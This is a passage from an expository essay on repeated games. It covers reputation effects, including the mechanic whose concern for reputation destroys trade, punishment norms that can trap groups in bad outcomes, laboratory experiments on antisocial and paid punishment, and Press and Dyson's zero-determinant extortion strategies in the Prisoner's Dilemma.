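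Borgs and colleagues also conclude that in games with three or more players, if a player's opponents all use the same fast learning rule, adopting that rule is not, in general, a best reply.

These results concern the worst case, and in many games the punishment is obvious. They also depend on how one models the players. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), a reply by Halpern, Pass and Seeman, shows that an approximate equilibrium is easy to find if the players have limited computing power and can send each other encrypted messages. The punishers can then coordinate their moves without the deviator predicting them.

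### Building a reputation

One player can gain the upper hand if it will be around for much longer than its opponents. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with a firm that serves a new customer in each round. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customized or a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Customized | Standard |
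|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the firm chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and each gets 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, the customer would buy the customized product, and the firm would get 2 and the customer 3. When the game repeats and everyone is certain of the firm's payoffs, a patient firm can get anything from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. Years of high effort give customers no particular reason to expect more of it, because the remaining game is always the same as the original.

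This changes if customers think there is even a one in a thousand chance that the firm is a "committed type", which always makes a high effort. Customers buy the standard product only if they think the chance of high effort is 50% or less. If the firm makes a high effort anyway, later customers at least double their estimate of the chance that it is the committed type. After this happens nine times, that estimate exceeds 50%, and every later customer buys the customized product.

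An ordinary firm can therefore imitate the committed type by choosing high effort in every round, and lose at most nine rounds of business in customized products. Even if all nine come at the start, it averages at least 2δ⁹, which is 1.83 when δ is 0.99. Because the firm always has this option, it earns at least this much in any equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved the general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. If opponents give some positive probability to a type that always plays the move the long-lived player would most like to commit to, then as that player becomes more patient, its lowest equilibrium payoff approaches or exceeds what the commitment would earn it.

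The customers gain here too, but reputation can also help a firm while hurting someone else. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, an established firm faces a possible rival. If the rival enters, each gets 2 if the firm accommodates it and −1 if the firm fights. If the rival stays out, the firm gets 5 and the rival gets 0. A patient firm with a reputation for fighting can get close to 5. The two firms' total rises from 4 to 5, but the rival loses the 2 it would have made. This total doesn't include the customers, who may be worse off with only one seller.

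One objection to such results is that they depend on which odd types players think are possible. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in long but finite two-player games, a theorist can get almost any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing a suitable kind of irrationality and giving it a tiny probability. The result for short-lived opponents is less vulnerable because, as Mailath and Samuelson stress, the bound depends only on the probability of the relevant committed type, whatever other types players consider possible.

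### When reputation doesn't help

Reputation requires a great deal of patience. In the example of the firm and its customers, the firm's guaranteed average payoff falls to about 0.77 when δ is 0.9, which is less than the 1 it can get with low effort. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that if opponents' choices can end the relationship, even a very patient player may in effect discount the future heavily. Levine (2021) found that in a game where short-lived players decide whether to enter, a moderately patient player can get stuck with a bad reputation, because a player who has one behaves dishonestly and so keeps it. For a middle range of patience, this is the only equilibrium.

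Opponents also need to see what the player does. Suppose customers can learn a firm's effort only by buying from it. If they expect low effort, they don't buy and never learn whether they were right. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium of such a game in which the firm earns nothing, even though customers think it might be committed to high effort. If customers buy but see only noisy signals of effort, an ordinary firm can profit from its reputation for a while, but customers eventually become almost certain that it isn't committed to high effort.

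Long-lived opponents are harder to influence, because they worry about how the other player will react later. Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from Klaus Schmidt, shown here with one payoff filled in:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −6, 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to build a reputation for playing Top, so that Column plays Left and both get 10. But in one equilibrium, Column alternates between Left and Right and averages about 9.5. Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row will switch to Bottom forever if Column breaks this pattern. If Column played Left every time, it would average 10 with a probability of 90% and at most 1 otherwise, for an expected average of at most 9.1. Column therefore keeps alternating, even though Row always plays Top and Left is the best reply to Top. Row averages about 2, so their combined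 average is about 11.5 instead of 20.

Reputation can fail to secure a good payoff even when the players' interests coincide completely. A lecture from Northwestern University (2023) presents an example by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas in which both players get 1 if they choose one particular pair of moves and 0 otherwise. If the players are equally and sufficiently patient, and the chance that the first player is committed to its move in that pair is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which that player gets almost nothing.

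Reputation is more reliable against a long-lived opponent when the move the controller wants to be known for already holds the opponent to its minmax payoff. The opponent then has no worse punishment to fear, so it may as well play its best reply. Fighting a rival in the entry example is such a move. So is defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a reputation for always defecting earns a player only 1, which it could get anyway.

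To get more, the controller needs a reputation for a conditional strategy such as the one-sided demand. According to *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, earlier research had found that a sufficiently patient player facing a single opponent can exploit small doubts to get nearly the highest payoff that still leaves the opponent its minmax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that would be about 4.33. A little noise can help, because the opponent learns from accidental punishments what will happen if it refuses. The same paper finds that a dominant player may get much less when it faces several long-lived opponents.

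### How a good reputation can destroy trade

Sometimes the desire for a good reputation makes everyone worse off. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a long-lived player whose concern for its reputation destroys all the gains from trade. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) present this player as a mechanic who serves a new motorist each round.

Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. If the mechanic does the right repair, both players gain, here by 1. If the mechanic does the wrong one, both lose more than that, here 2. If the motorist doesn't hire the mechanic, both get 0. Their interests are identical, so an ordinary mechanic who served each motorist only once would always be honest.

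Now suppose motorists think there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is a bad type who replaces every engine. They can see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half the cars, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, while a single tune-up proves otherwise.

| Engine replacements in a row | Chance that the mechanic is bad, if ordinary mechanics are honest |
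|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |

A bad mechanic does the right repair half the time, so hiring one gives a motorist an average payoff of −0.5, compared with 1 for hiring an honest one. Motorists therefore stop hiring a mechanic once the chance that the mechanic is bad exceeds two-thirds, which happens after five replacements in a row. They then see no more repairs, so the mechanic can never regain their trust.

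Suppose an ordinary mechanic has replaced four engines in a row and now sees a car that needs a new one. If they replace the engine, they get 1 and no one will hire them again. If they do a tune-up, they lose 2 now but prove that they aren't the bad type, so they can expect 1 in every later round, assuming that motorists hire a mechanic they know to be ordinary. The tune-up is better if δ is above 3/4, so a patient mechanic will give every car a tune-up at this point, whatever it needs.

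The fifth motorist can work this out and stays away, because a bad mechanic would replace the engine, an ordinary one would do a tune-up, and either repair is wrong half the time. Four replacements in a row are therefore enough to end the business, so the mechanic has the same reason to do an unnecessary tune-up after three. The fourth motorist foresees this and stays away as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, so even the first never hires the mechanic.

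Doubt and a visible record together cause the loss. If motorists had the same doubts but couldn't see past repairs, they would hire the mechanic every time. An ordinary mechanic would get 1 per round, and motorists would average 0.85. With a full record, everyone gets 0. Ely and colleagues mention an argument by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps for this kind of baseline, which keeps people's doubts the same and changes only whether they can see how the player treated others.

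A shorter record would also solve the problem in this example. If motorists could see only the last four repairs, even four engine replacements would put the chance that the mechanic was bad at only 64%, and motorists would still hire the mechanic if they expected an ordinary one to be honest. An ordinary mechanic would then have no reason to do unnecessary tune-ups.

The mechanic can't choose to avoid having a reputation, as a leader might decline to commit, because motorists will judge the repairs whatever the mechanic intends. The mechanic would do better if able to commit to honesty. Instead, being judged on past repairs gives the mechanic a reason to look honest, and after a run of bad engines, looking honest conflicts with being honest.

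Ely and colleagues found that the same thing can happen in a wider class of games, including some with doctors, stockbrokers or other expert advisers. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the expert could do to attract them must carry some risk of making the expert look like a bad type. The expert must also be able to avoid looking bad by giving worse service. The result still holds if customers think the expert might be committed to honesty, as long as they don't think this too likely.

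Ely and Välimäki show that the collapse can be avoided when all the parties, including the customers, have long-run objectives. A company that owns many cars, for instance, may hire a mechanic with a doubtful record because it can use what it learns later, while a motorist who comes only once has no such reason. But long relationships aren't always enough. *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* models a client who repeatedly decides whether to keep relying on an expert who wants only to be kept on for as long as possible. The expert's concern for reputation can still be far too strong.

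## Can punishment trap a group in an outcome that everyone dislikes?

Punishment can keep a group in an outcome that is bad for every member, even when they all want the same thing. No controller is needed if each player expects the others to punish anyone who behaves differently.

Jessica Taylor described an extreme case in 2023. In every round, each of a hundred prisoners sets a dial to a number from 30 to 100. The temperature in all the cells, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the settings. The heat is painful but can't kill anyone, and each prisoner's payoff is minus the temperature. Turning one dial down by 1 cools everyone by 0.01 degrees, including the prisoner who turns it. In a single round, 30 is therefore each prisoner's best setting whatever the others do, and the only Nash equilibrium has everyone at 30.

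If the game continues indefinitely, the prisoners could instead follow a rule that requires everyone to set their dial to 99 in the first round. If anyone sets a dial below the required number, the required number for the next round is 100. Otherwise it is 99.

### Why nobody turns down the dial

Suppose one prisoner sets 30 when the rule requires 99. The average falls by 69/100, so everyone is 0.69 degrees cooler for one round. In the next round everyone sets 100 instead of 99, which makes it 1 degree hotter. The prisoner therefore gains by disobeying only if the discount factor δ is below 0.69.

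The prisoners must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A prisoner who sets 30 when the rule requires 100 lowers that round's temperature by 0.70 degrees, but the group then has to spend another round at 100 instead of returning to 99. Punishing is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least 0.70. No prisoner can then gain by breaking the rule at any point, so the rule is a subgame perfect equilibrium. A prisoner who always sets 30 gets 98.31 degrees once and 99.3 degrees in every later round, which is worse for a patient prisoner than a constant 99.

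If a prisoner fails to punish, another round of punishment follows, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player scheme. Without this rule, each prisoner could set 30 during the punishment round and gain 0.70 degrees with no later penalty, so the threat of punishment would not be credible.

The folk theorem allows outcomes like this because a prisoner acting alone can't get the temperature below 99.3 if the other 99 set their dials to 100. The three players in the matching game could always count on an average payoff of at least 1/4, but the prisoners have hardly any protection, since setting every dial to 100 punishes all of them.

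No single prisoner is in control. Each one obeys because the other 99 would punish disobedience, and each would join in punishing anyone else who disobeyed. All of them are 69 degrees worse off than in the equilibrium of the one-round game, so the outcome meets the strictest standard for a lower collective payoff.

### How easily would the trap break?

The example looks absurd partly because a temperature of 99 leaves little room for punishment. Two prisoners who both set 30 forever would bring the temperature down to 98.6 even if the other 98 punished them in every round, so a pair who trusted each other could escape that outcome.

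Small mistakes also undo it. If each prisoner accidentally sets the dial too low in 1% of rounds, there is only a 37% chance that the other 99 all get it right. Whenever one of them slips, the next round will be at 100 anyway, so a deliberate deviation adds no punishment. The expected penalty for disobeying drops to about 0.37 degrees, while the gain is still about 0.69.

A trap with a lower normal setting is milder but much harder to escape if the punishment is still one round at 100, as the table shows.

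| Normal setting | Lowest δ that sustains it | Prisoners who must hold out together to gain | Highest rate of slips it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 95 | 0.14 | 8 | 1.9% |
| 90 | 0.07 | 15 | 2.6% |
| 80 | 0.04 | 29 | 3.3% |

The third column assumes that the others keep punishing, and the last assumes that the prisoners are almost perfectly patient. At 80 degrees the punishment is 20 degrees worse than normal life, so even fairly impatient prisoners will obey.

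Another weakness of all four versions is that the equilibrium depends on everyone expecting an offender to return to the rule. If one prisoner sets 30 in every round and the others realise that this will never change, they know the rule will require 100 in every future round. They then have nothing to lose by disobeying, so they may as well set 30 too.

A graded punishment fixes this. Suppose the required setting is normally 90 and rises by 1 for each prisoner who set the dial too low in the last round, up to a maximum of 100. One permanent rebel raises it to 91, but a second offender would raise it to 92, so the others still have a reason to obey. With a discount factor of 0.8, this rule can withstand nine permanent rebels. A tenth raises the setting to its maximum, and the others then lose that reason to obey because another offender can't raise it further. Occasional slips do little damage,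 because ten in the same round would be very unusual.

Prisoners who can talk have an easier way out. After someone disobeys, all hundred would be better off if they agreed to skip the punishment, and nobody would object, because their interests are identical. If they expect to reach such an agreement, the threat won't deter anyone from disobeying. But they need a way to discuss the rule safely. If they also treat proposing a change as an offence, as people do with some real taboos, the first person to suggest one takes the same risk as the first to turn down a dial.

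The hardest objection to answer is that nothing explains how the prisoners would come to follow this rule. The repeated game has equilibria at every temperature from 30 to just below 99.3, and there is no mathematical reason to expect one near the top. A rule might survive from a time when it was useful, for instance if the building used to be freezing and the prisoners punished anyone who didn't help heat it. Or people might bring a rule from other situations where it makes sense.

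### Cooperation "or anything else"

Biologists and anthropologists reached a similar conclusion by studying which behaviours would last in a population. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled groups whose members repeatedly decide whether to take an action that itself lowers their payoff, and then whether to punish one another. In the model, strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

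In a model where people punish only those who refuse to cooperate, people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, while everyone in the group benefits from the cooperation it produces. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the result, punishment may spread at first if it brings the punisher enough private benefit, but it can't become more than modestly common.

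Players who follow Boyd and Richerson's "moralistic" strategy avoid the problem by also punishing people who fail to punish. In a simplified example with invented numbers, everyone in a group of ten follows this strategy. Performing the required act lowers a player's payoff by 5. Each punishment lowers the target's payoff by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. Someone who refuses to perform the act avoids losing 5 but loses 9, because all nine others punish them. Someone who performs the act but won't punish a refuser avoids losing 0.3 but also loses 9.

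Neither comparison depends on whether the act helps the group. Punishment can therefore stabilise a useless or harmful act just as well as a helpful one, as long as being punished is worse for the individual than complying.

The trap depends mainly on punishing people who fail to punish. Without this, a person who never punishes saves 0.3 each time someone refuses and loses nothing. Such people would gradually become more common, until too few punishers remained to deter refusal. But people then need a reason to punish a non-punisher, or someone who failed to punish a non-punisher, and so on. Henrich and Boyd proposed that a slight tendency to copy the majority would be enough. Occasions to punish become rarer at each further level, so people save less by not punishing, until the tendency to conform outweighs the savings.

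The model is better at explaining why a bad norm could last than how one could begin. In the example above, a lone moralist among nine refusers would lose 5 by performing the act and 2.7 by punishing the others. Each refuser would lose only 1 from being punished and so would have little reason to change.

### Do people enforce harmful norms?

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues tested the idea with 232 students in Melbourne in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017). They adapted the public goods game, the standard laboratory test of cooperation, in which each group member decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common account that pays out equally to everyone. In the usual version, contributing costs the individual but benefits the group. Abbink and colleagues lowered the return so that contributing no longer benefited the group.

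Groups of four played for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 30 units and could contribute up to 20. In the harmful version, each unit contributed paid 0.2 to every member, so the group got back only 0.8 for each unit. In the neutral version, it paid 0.25 to each member, so the group broke even. In half the groups, members could also punish one another after seeing what everyone had contributed. A penalty point cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3.

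| Version | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (group gets back 0.8 per unit) | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Neutral (group gets back 1 per unit) | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Allowing punishment made contributions several times higher in both versions, and players mostly punished those who contributed less than the others. In the harmful version, the extra contributions cost each player an average of 10.8 units over the whole game. The penalties probably caused a larger loss. In the first 19 rounds, groups in this version handed out an average of 39 penalty points, and each point destroyed 4 units, for a loss of about 39 units per player. The median was only 12 points, so a few groups account for much of that loss.

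These losses are small compared with the 600 units that each player received during the game, and an average contribution of 3.4 out of 20 is far less extreme than the prisoners' 99 degrees. The players' interests also differed, because each unit contributed in the harmful version cost the contributor 0.8 but gave each of the other three players 0.2. Someone might therefore punish low contributors simply to make money from their later contributions.

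Abbink and colleagues tested whether the players shared a norm by showing the instructions to 115 other people and asking them how socially appropriate each level of contribution was. They paid these raters for matching the most common answer, so that the raters would report what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as "very inappropriate", although it was the best choice for the group. Some raters also saw the record of a real game with punishment, and those who saw more punishment judged zero contributions more harshly.

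This result suggests how a group could end up with a wasteful rule. The players seem to have arrived with ideas about fairness or generosity that work well in most group projects, and punishment helped to keep them acting on those ideas where doing so was harmful. Abbink and colleagues couldn't tell whether the players were following a social norm, which depends on what others approve of, or a personal moral commitment.

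A wasteful norm may also bring benefits that the game leaves out. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (2020) treats conforming to such a norm as an investment in trust, which could benefit the same people when they deal with each other later. On this view, exchanging presents that nobody wants might be worthwhile. Abbink and colleagues' experiment measured the loss only within its 20 rounds, compared with groups that couldn't punish.

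### Punishing the people who help

A prisoner who turns down the dial helps everyone and gets punished for it. People in experiments also sometimes punish those who help the group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the ordinary public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, or 1.6 in total. In the rounds with punishment, a player could spend one token to take three from someone else.

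In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This "antisocial" punishment was rare in cities such as Boston and Melbourne, but in others, including Muscat and Athens, players punished these contributors about as harshly as free riders.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
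| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. Where contributions didn't rise, groups still paid for the punishments, so their total payoffs were lower than without punishment.

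Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors. In the combined data from all the cities, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next, though the pattern was clear in only seven cities when each was analyzed separately. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

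Cities with more antisocial punishment had much lower contributions, but comparing cities can't show which causes the other. When Herrmann and colleagues compared groups within the same city, one extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed per player, compared with 2.2 when they pooled all the cities. Other differences between the cities therefore explain some of the overall pattern, but not all of it.

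*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how many people cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Antisocial punishment increased when more people cooperated, whereas across cities it is more common where cooperation is lower. One explanation for both findings is that antisocial punishment discourages cooperation, rather than low cooperation encouraging antisocial punishment.

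The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that people will enforce "anything else". Participants mainly punished defection, even when most people defected, although the majority's behaviour had some influence. Abbink and colleagues' players fit this pattern, because contributing looked like cooperation even when it wasted money. Ordinary people might find it harder to sustain a norm by punishing one another if it doesn't resemble fairness or generosity.

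### When punishment pays for itself

Even when punishment enforces a useful norm, the group can lose if the fines cost more than the extra cooperation brings in. Early experiments often found such a loss, but they rarely lasted more than ten rounds. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that this was too short, and in 2008 they compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that the 207 participants played in fixed groups of three and knew how long the game would last. Each token contributed paid half a token to every member of the group.

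| Effect of allowing punishment, per player and round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |

Contributions in the short game should have raised earnings by 1.8 tokens per round, since each token contributed adds half a token to the group's total. Earnings instead fell by 4.7 tokens, so punishment must have cost each player about 6.5 tokens per round. In the long game, the same calculation gives a cost of only about 1.8 tokens. Players who expected 50 rounds contributed more and punished less from the start. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news release about the study, the possibility of punishment was often enough, so players seldom had to use it. Earnings dropped sharply in the final round, when good behaviour could no longer bring future rewards.

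Later work has made this result look less general. Engelmann and Nikiforakis pointed out that the 50-round experiment limited how players could punish and, in particular, made retaliation hard. They ran a 30-round version that allowed retaliation and a wider range of strategies, and found no sign that group earnings rose over time relative to groups without punishment.

The benefit of punishment may also come too late if early losses weaken the group. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of hunters who punish a lazy companion. The fight leaves both sides with less energy for the next day's hunt, so they eat less and hunt worse the day after. In most experiments, players start each round with new money, which hides this effect. When Rockenbach and Wolff let earnings carry over between rounds, early punishment could cancel the long-run gain, and few groups succeeded.

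Letting only one member punish can reduce the waste. In *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* (2019), groups with one punisher contributed about as much as groups in which everyone could punish, but kept more of their earnings. A sole punisher doesn't have to coordinate with other punishers or deal with their retaliation.

A punisher from outside the group can reduce cooperation if they are paid to punish. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, gave one player $20 to keep or split equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first. In a one-round experiment with 950 participants, people were less willing to share when the punisher earned a bonus for punishing than when there was no punisher. Unpaid punishers made no clear difference.

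In a repeated version, paid punishers fined selfish players more often than unpaid punishers did (72% of the time against 51%), but they also fined sharers more often (23% against 8%). Sharing fell as soon as the paid punishers appeared, before they had fined anyone. Alam and Rai argue that payment hides the punisher's motive, so people can no longer assume that sharing will protect them from fines or that the punisher cares about sharing.

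The people who stood to receive the money didn't foresee this. Alam and Rai asked 399 of them to choose the kind of punisher that would maximise their own earnings. The largest share, 42.5%, chose a paid punisher. Receivers tended to prefer paid punishers who could impose severe fines, which reduced their earnings by about 20% compared with having no punisher. Sharing recovered when the rules allowed punishers to fine only people who had kept all the money.

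## Can one player fix the payoff relation whatever the other does?

Press and Dyson found that one player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. For example, Row can ensure that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times Column's. Column's moves still affect both payoffs, but they can only shift the pair of payoffs along the line Row has picked. Press and Dyson called strategies that force such a relation "zero-determinant".

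### How Row forces the relation

Row needs to remember only the last round. If C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with Row's move first, the outcome of that round was CC, CD, DC or DD. Row's strategy then consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome. In one of Press and Dyson's examples, these are 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD.

Over a long game, each outcome occurs in some share of the rounds. Call these shares v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD). They depend on both players' strategies, so Row can't choose them. But Row can't stop cooperating twice without starting again in between, so over a long game it stops about as often as it starts. With these probabilities, Row stops cooperating 4/26 of the time after CC and 13/26 of the time after CD. It starts cooperating 7/26 of the time after DC and never after DD. In the long run, therefore,

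4/26 × v(CC) + 13/26 × v(CD) = 7/26 × v(DC).

The numbers 4, 13 and 7 come from the payoffs. In the table, a player's surplus is its payoff minus the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

| Last round | Row's surplus | Column's surplus | Row's surplus − 3 × Column's | Row's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
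| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row's switching probabilities are the numbers in the fourth column divided by 26. Since Row's switches balance, the fourth column must average zero over the game, and Row's average surplus must be three times Column's. The argument doesn't depend on how Column plays, so the ratio holds even if Column has a longer memory.

The same method works for other relations. Suppose Row wants α × (its own average) + β × (Column's average) + γ to equal zero. For each outcome, Row puts the two payoffs into the formula and adds 1 if it cooperated or 0 if it defected. If all four results lie between 0 and 1, Row can use them as its probabilities of cooperating. In the example, Row could divide by any number from 13 up, instead of 26. A larger divisor makes Row react more slowly but leaves the relation unchanged.

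This proof follows *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). Press and Dyson's proof expresses the combination of average payoffs through a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. One column of the grid depends only on Row's strategy. If Row makes that column identical to the column that holds the payoffs, the determinant is zero, and so is the combination.

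### What extortion does to the total

A strategy that claims a multiple of the other player's surplus is called extortionate, and the multiple is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, Column's behaviour has these effects:

| Column's behaviour | Row's average | Column's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | 4.08 |
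| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |

If Column always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. Row's switches balance when 4 × v(CC) = 7 × v(DC), so Row cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in the rest. Column can't do better, because on Row's line a higher payoff for Column would mean a higher one for Row too, and the game has no such outcome.

The total of 5.64 is 3.64 more than under mutual defection and 0.36 less than under mutual cooperation. Compared with mutual cooperation, Row gains 0.73 and Column loses 1.09. A one-sided demand backed by the threat of permanent defection gives the same payoffs if Row defects in 4/11 of the rounds, but the current strategy doesn't require Row to punish Column forever. If Column refuses for a while and then starts cooperating, Row will gradually start cooperating too.

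As the factor grows, the best payoffs approach the same limits as under the one-sided demand, 4.33 for Row and 1 for Column. With a factor of 5, they are 3.94 and 1.59. Press and Dyson simulated a Column that changed its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its own payoff. All ten runs they show ended at the payoffs that full cooperation gives, but they didn't prove that this always happens.

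A Column that understands the situation can also refuse to cooperate, in the hope that Row will lower the factor. Column then loses 1 for every 3 that Row loses. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if Row is watching and willing to change, because otherwise Column lowers its own payoff and gains nothing.

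Extortion therefore depends on commitment. If Column always cooperates, Row's best reply is to defect every time and get 5, so extortion and unconditional cooperation aren't a Nash equilibrium. Row has to stick with extortion anyway, because a Column that adapts would soon stop cooperating with a player who always defects.

### Fixing the other player's payoff, or being generous

Row can also fix Column's average payoff at any level from 1 to 3. To hold it at 2, Row can cooperate with probability 2/3 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 1/3 after DD. Row's own payoff still depends on what Column does. If Column always cooperates, Row gets 3.67. If Column always defects, Row gets 0.75, which is less than the 1 it could guarantee itself by always defecting. Column gets 2 in both cases, so its own payoff gives it no reason to prefer either, though the total is 5.67 in the first and 2.75 in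 the second.

Row can't fix its own payoff in a useful way. Under a general test in Dimou and McAvoy (2025), *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Row can hold a quantity at a target only if it has one way of playing a round that keeps the quantity at or above the target whatever Column does, and another that keeps it at or below. Column's payoff passes this test for targets from 1 to 3, since Column gets at least 3 when Row cooperates and at most 1 when Row defects. But Row can't hold its own payoff at 2, because it can't guarantee itself at least 2 in a round if Column might defect.

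If both players know about these strategies, each can fix the other's payoff at 3. Neither can then gain by defecting, because neither can affect its own payoff.

A generous Row accepts the larger share of the shortfall from mutual cooperation, whereas an extortionate Row claims the larger share of the surplus over mutual defection. With a factor of 3, Row's average payoff falls three times as far below 3 as Column's. One such strategy always cooperates after CC and DC, and cooperates with probability 2/11 after CD and 4/11 after DD. Row never averages more than Column, but Column's best reply is still to cooperate fully, and then both get 3.

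### Why extortion doesn't take over a population

When two extortioners meet, each gets only the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Each one's surplus over that payoff would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. This hinders the spread of extortion among players who copy success, even though an extortioner never does worse than its opponent.

The table below gives each row strategy's average payoff against each column strategy. The extortioner and the generous player both use a factor of 3.

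| | Extortioner | Always cooperates | Generous | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 3.73 | 2.5 | 1 |
| **Always cooperates** | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Generous** | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| **Always defects** | 1 | 5 | 2.23 | 1 |

Suppose everyone in a large population cooperates unconditionally and gets 3. A single extortioner would get 3.73, so others copy it. As extortioners multiply, they meet each other more often, and their advantage disappears once they make up 4/9 of the population. Everyone then averages 2.52. The extortioners do worse than if nobody extorted, even though each of them outscores every cooperator it meets.

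Hilbe and colleagues found that a mixture of extortioners and cooperators can exist in the donation game, a version of the dilemma in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. They also found that three other well-known strategies can each invade this mixture: always defecting; "tit-for-tat", which copies the opponent's last move; and "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round.

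Generous players do much better than extortioners when players copy higher-scoring strategies. A lone extortioner among generous players gets 2.5 while they get 3 from each other, so copying removes extortion. Copying also spreads generosity from a lone generous player among extortioners, who gets 1.5 while they get 1 from each other.

In a very small group, lowering others' payoffs can help a player as much as raising its own. In a group of one unconditional cooperator and two extortioners, the cooperator averages 1.91. Each extortioner gets 3.73 from the cooperator and 1 from the other extortioner, for an average of 2.36. With nine extortioners instead of two, the cooperator still averages 1.91, but the extortioners mostly meet each other and average only 1.30. The cooperator scores higher than the extortioners once the group has more than four members. Above the same size, a lone extortioner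 among generous players also falls behind.

Hilbe and colleagues got a similar result from simulations in which players could adopt any strategy based only on the previous round. Selection favoured extortion only in very small populations. With their settings, extortion did poorly once there were more than ten players, as strategies similar to win-stay, lose-shift took over. Larger populations also had higher average payoffs.

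Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. In a population of defectors, an extortioner gets the same payoff as everyone else, so extortion can spread by chance. If the population is large enough, players using win-stay, lose-shift can replace the extortioners once defectors are rare. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) describes extortion as a "Trojan horse" in models where players are arranged in a spatial structure.

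Other work supports the main finding. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) used the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs and found that the zero-determinant strategies it tested didn't prevail in large populations. It also considered players who recognise their own kind by a tag and extort only outsiders, which avoids the losses that extortioners impose on each other. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous strategies resist replacement in all but the smallest populations and can replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy. When players could adopt any strategy for the repeated game, selection disproportionately favoured generous ones.

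Extortion can last, however, when the two sides belong to different populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. When both evolved at about the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they did better at first, because they adjusted quickly to each host. But in the long run, the hosts came to extort them, and the symbionts adapted by cooperating. In one simulation, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus on average.

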